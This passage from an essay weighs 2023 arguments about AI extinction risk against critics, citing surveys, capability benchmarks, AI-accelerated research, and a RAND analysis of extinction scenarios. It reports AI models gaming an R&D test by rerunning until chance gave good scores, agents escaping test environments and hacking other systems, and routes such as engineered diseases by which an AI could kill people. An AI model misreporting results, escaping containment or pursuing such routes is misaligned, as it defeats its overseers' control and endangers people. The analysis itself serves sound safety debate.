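The paper's main weakness is that it cannot compare the actual world with one in which nobody warned of extinction. Legislators passed deepfake laws, but without the warnings they might have passed more.

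The two concerns can also appear together. The states suing OpenAI complain about both harm to teenagers and rogue AI agents that hacked other companies. Idaho's lawyers mention "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in June for Study 3.

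Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large the impact would be if they happened. Study 3 combined all three measures.

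The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
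| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, although this effect was weaker in Study 3, which used a 10-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate risks, and in Study 1 they increased it. Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

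Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 favors the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The plausible range implied by Study 3 is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results justify. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

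Five headlines are also a brief exposure compared with months of news. The control group saw no headlines, so the experiments did not test what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests. Survey answers also do not show what legislators and foundations will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on agendas, funding and regulation.

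### News, laws, funding and research

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used an LLM to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 percent covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 33 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7 percent covered existential risks. Twice as many covered cognitive risks, including overreliance on AI, which is one of Eisikovits's concerns. Extinction did not dominate the coverage, but these totals do not show which stories were most prominent or what editors left out.

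American states have also passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. They enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, including 67 on deepfakes, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced models in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026.

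Brennen also reports a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms that Bender and Hanna emphasize. Colorado sharply cut back its 2024 law providing such protection. Brennen suspects that the Trump administration's efforts to limit state AI laws influenced what states passed this year, and does not mention fear of extinction as a cause.

Attention to existential risk has varied more at international summits. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, which is some evidence that it crowded out present harms. Brookings noted that policymakers had moved away from the subject by the Paris summit of 2025.

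Early data on public interest and funding showed little sign of distraction. Swoboda and colleagues point to Google searches about AI ethics, which grew or held steady in 2023. In August of that year, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before that spring's warnings.

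Ten foundations later pledged a larger sum, $500 million over five years, to give people a say in the future of AI, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The coalition announced its first $18 million in grants in May 2026, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Work on present harms is evidently still being funded, though nobody can say how much money it would have received without the warnings about extinction.

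Research gives the critics more support. Silva and Oduro used LLMs to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the share on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent and overtook the share on AI ethics, which stayed between 5 and 7 percent. At the technical conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. The number of ethics papers still rose from 318 to 1,213 a year because the conferences grew.

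But more safety research does not necessarily mean more attention to extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others studied how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave.

Silva and Oduro also found that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Their definitions explain part of the gap, since they class most work on social bias as ethics and do not count catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people. Still, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of 6,442 papers, found that more than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

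The critics have a better case about companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out which dangers would require them to act. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and that most set no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Other companies may deal with bias under separate policies, but under most of these frameworks, a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs would not trigger any safeguards.

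## Whether the evidence bears out either side's view of AI

How much attention the risk of extinction deserves depends partly on what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. Hunt and his critics disagreed about both in 2023. Some of the evidence Hunt cited was weaker than he thought, and later events have made claims on both sides out of date.

### The 36 percent

Hunt wrote that 36 percent of AI experts in a 2023 survey feared that AI development might result in a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, who ran their survey in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The results cover 327 people, about 5 percent of those eligible, who had recently published in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

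The researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed. A person can find an outcome plausible without expecting it. The statement also did not mention self-improvement or escape from human control, so someone worried about a faulty missile-warning system could agree with it as readily as Hunt could. Respondents never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which was the researchers' label for the question.

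Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, repeated the result in 2023. IEEE Spectrum still described the respondents as NLP researchers when it covered the index. But Fortune's headline for Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, attributed the view to "a third of researchers" in a new Stanford report. Hunt's "2023 survey of AI experts" probably came from coverage like this.

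The figure may also understate concern, since some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement. The survey is therefore good evidence that many specialists took large-scale danger seriously before ChatGPT, but it does not show how many shared Hunt's fear.

### GPT-4's exam results and the "Sparks" paper

Hunt's main evidence of rapid progress is GPT-4's reported jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4 comes close to the 90th percentile when compared with people who took the Illinois exam in February, most of whom were repeating it after failing in July. It ranks at about the 68th percentile among July test takers and about the 62nd among first-time test takers. Among those who passed, it ranks slightly below the middle overall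 and at about the 15th percentile on the essays.

Hunt also wrote of "similar improvements in dozens of other standardized tests", but GPT-4's gain on the bar exam was exceptional. It rose 80 percentile points on that exam, compared with 40 on the law school admission test and none on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Martínez still considers GPT-4 an impressive leap over its predecessor. Hunt was right that LLMs were improving fast, but he chose the example that made their progress look greatest.

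Hunt also slightly misquoted the Microsoft paper. He wrote that the researchers found "sparks of advanced general intelligence" in GPT-4, but the title, as Bender and Hanna give it, has "Artificial" instead of "advanced". This matters little, because Hunt also quoted the researchers' description of GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. A better reason for caution about the paper's claim is that Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, so its researchers were not neutral judges of GPT-4.

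### AlphaZero and open-ended research

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself and used the results to adjust how it judged positions and chose moves. The improved version then played more games, and the cycle repeated. Every chess game gives a clear result, the rules never change, and a computer can play a game very quickly.

AlphaZero beat the conventional chess program Stockfish by judging positions better. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The same design also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as *Learning to Play* (2026) describes.

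However, people wrote AlphaZero's learning method, and it did not change during the nine hours of training. A self-improving AI would have to invent better learning methods, and testing one can take weeks and a lot of computing power.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can raise a score by trial and error. They say it cannot use the same method to choose which hypotheses are worth testing or to recognize that a whole approach has failed. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* introduces the intelligence explosion with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go, but adds that people still set the goals and decide which changes count as progress.

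Some parts of AI research resemble chess. For example, a change to a training program either makes it run faster or does not. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI agents beat human experts at such tasks. AlphaZero is a reasonable model for those parts of the research, but weak evidence that AI could take over the rest.

### Reasoning and planning since 2023

Bender and Hanna wrote that LLMs have no understanding of text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. The toy answers every question with a stock phrase, so any meaning comes from the person who asked. Specialists were already divided on whether language models could understand text. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

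Mathematics is a good test of the comparison because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how generously it is read. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. Both take every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column, and multiply the chosen numbers together. The determinant then adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all.

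Shortcuts let a computer find the determinant quickly, even for a large grid. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. The number of steps the permanent needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, without relying on a reader's interpretation. Since nobody had solved the problem before, the models could not have copied the answer from their training data. Bender and Hanna had complained that outsiders could not test whether LLMs solve new problems, and this is such a test. The claim that the models cannot reason is no longer tenable in any sense that matters for safety, though one can still deny that they understand mathematics as people do. Bender and Hanna's case about present harms does not depend on that claim, since a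 wrongful arrest does the same damage whether or not the software can reason.

Eisikovits argued that existing AI was far from being able to make complicated plans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this. It gives models software tasks, records how long skilled people need for the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists these results:

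| Year | Model | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Even so, going from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase in about three years, or one doubling roughly every five months.

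Eisikovits's description fit GPT-4 but is out of date. A long software task requires an agent to break a goal into steps, notice mistakes and change course. This is still much easier than scheming against people who are trying to stop the agent, for which a 50% success rate would be poor.

Progress has also been uneven. In November 2026, METR reported that AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but performed less well where success requires judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

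### Has AI begun to improve itself?

Hunt wrote in May 2023 that AI able to improve itself "may be not more than a few years away" and might already exist. Nothing suggests that it existed then, when the best public model could handle software tasks of about four minutes. His estimate of "a few years" is harder to judge because it has no exact end date.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialized chips to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique recently published by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

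Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their records show that they knew this would be misleading. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique during training did better but did not match it, so finding the right idea was not the only difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims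 within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. But the agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

These experiments test whether AI can replace researchers. The evidence is more favorable to Hunt on whether AI can speed up research while people remain in charge. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies'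 models.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

A doubling of speed could lead to very different futures, depending on whether it repeats. Suppose a company used to need a year for each generation of AI and now needs six months. If its speed stays there, it will produce four generations in two years. But if every generation doubles the speed again, the next ones will take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. These times add up to less than a year however many generations there are. The time needed to run experiments and build data centers would break the pattern at some point, but nobody knows how soon.

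Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But it has measured roughly one doubling, which is not enough to tell a lasting trend from a single improvement.

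Hunt's "few years" therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2023. But he predicted self-improvement "with no human intervention", which had not happened by early December 2026.

### A year's work in one second

Hunt wrote that a superintelligent AI could do in about one second what would take 100 software engineers a year or more. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so that would be roughly 30 million times faster in calendar time.

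For comparison, GitHub used AI agents in 2026 to rebuild the software behind its Copilot coding assistant, which came to more than 800,000 lines. The rebuild took about three and a half months, according to the Engineer's Codex article *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). The engineer who led it estimated that a whole team would once have needed one or two years, which implies a speed-up of between three and seven times.

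That comparison relies on one engineer's estimate of a project that nobody carried out the old way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more careful, though much smaller, comparison. METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up over the older model.

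The speed in GitHub's result would have to double another 22 or 23 times to reach Hunt's figure. Hunt was describing a future superintelligence, so a modest speed-up in 2026 does not refute him. But his figure isn't based on any measurement, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because an AI that worked a hundred times faster than its supervisors would already be very hard to supervise.

### Agents outside their test environments

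Hunt's central claim is that people will be unable to control superintelligent AI. No such AI exists to test this on, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that weaker AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. METR has investigated the agents' behavior in one incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

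Such incidents are evidence against Bender and Hanna's treatment of loss of control as pure fantasy. They also support part of Hunt's case, since safeguards that fail against today's agents are unlikely to contain a far more capable one.

But they are failures of particular safeguards, and Hunt claims that every possible safeguard would fail. Each failure exposes a weakness that developers can learn from when they build the next safeguard. People also found out what the agents had done in these cases, but that is only moderately reassuring, because an escape that nobody noticed would not appear in any disclosure.

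### From loss of control to extinction

Even if people lost control of an AI, it might not be able to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, studied this question with two colleagues and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

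The team considered three threats:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, and there are not enough weapons to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Engineered diseases** are a plausible route. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but an AI could probably combine several to kill nearly everyone. It would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
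- **Ordinary climate change** would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. But a few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The analysis weakens Hunt's nuclear example. A nuclear war started by AI could kill millions, as he wrote, but would probably not cause extinction. For the same reason, the 36 percent in the NLP survey may not have been thinking of extinction.

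Vermeer concludes that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that goal, gained control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help it and concealed its actions, and kept operating after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident. He nevertheless opposes a general halt, because people value the benefits of AI too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

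The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI that had already taken control could easily kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which people can still resist or hide, but it assumes that the AI's control is complete and permanent, and Hunt has not established that an AI would gain such control.

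RAND also considered only human extinction. An AI that permanently ruled the survivors would be an existential catastrophe too, and it would not have to reach every isolated community.
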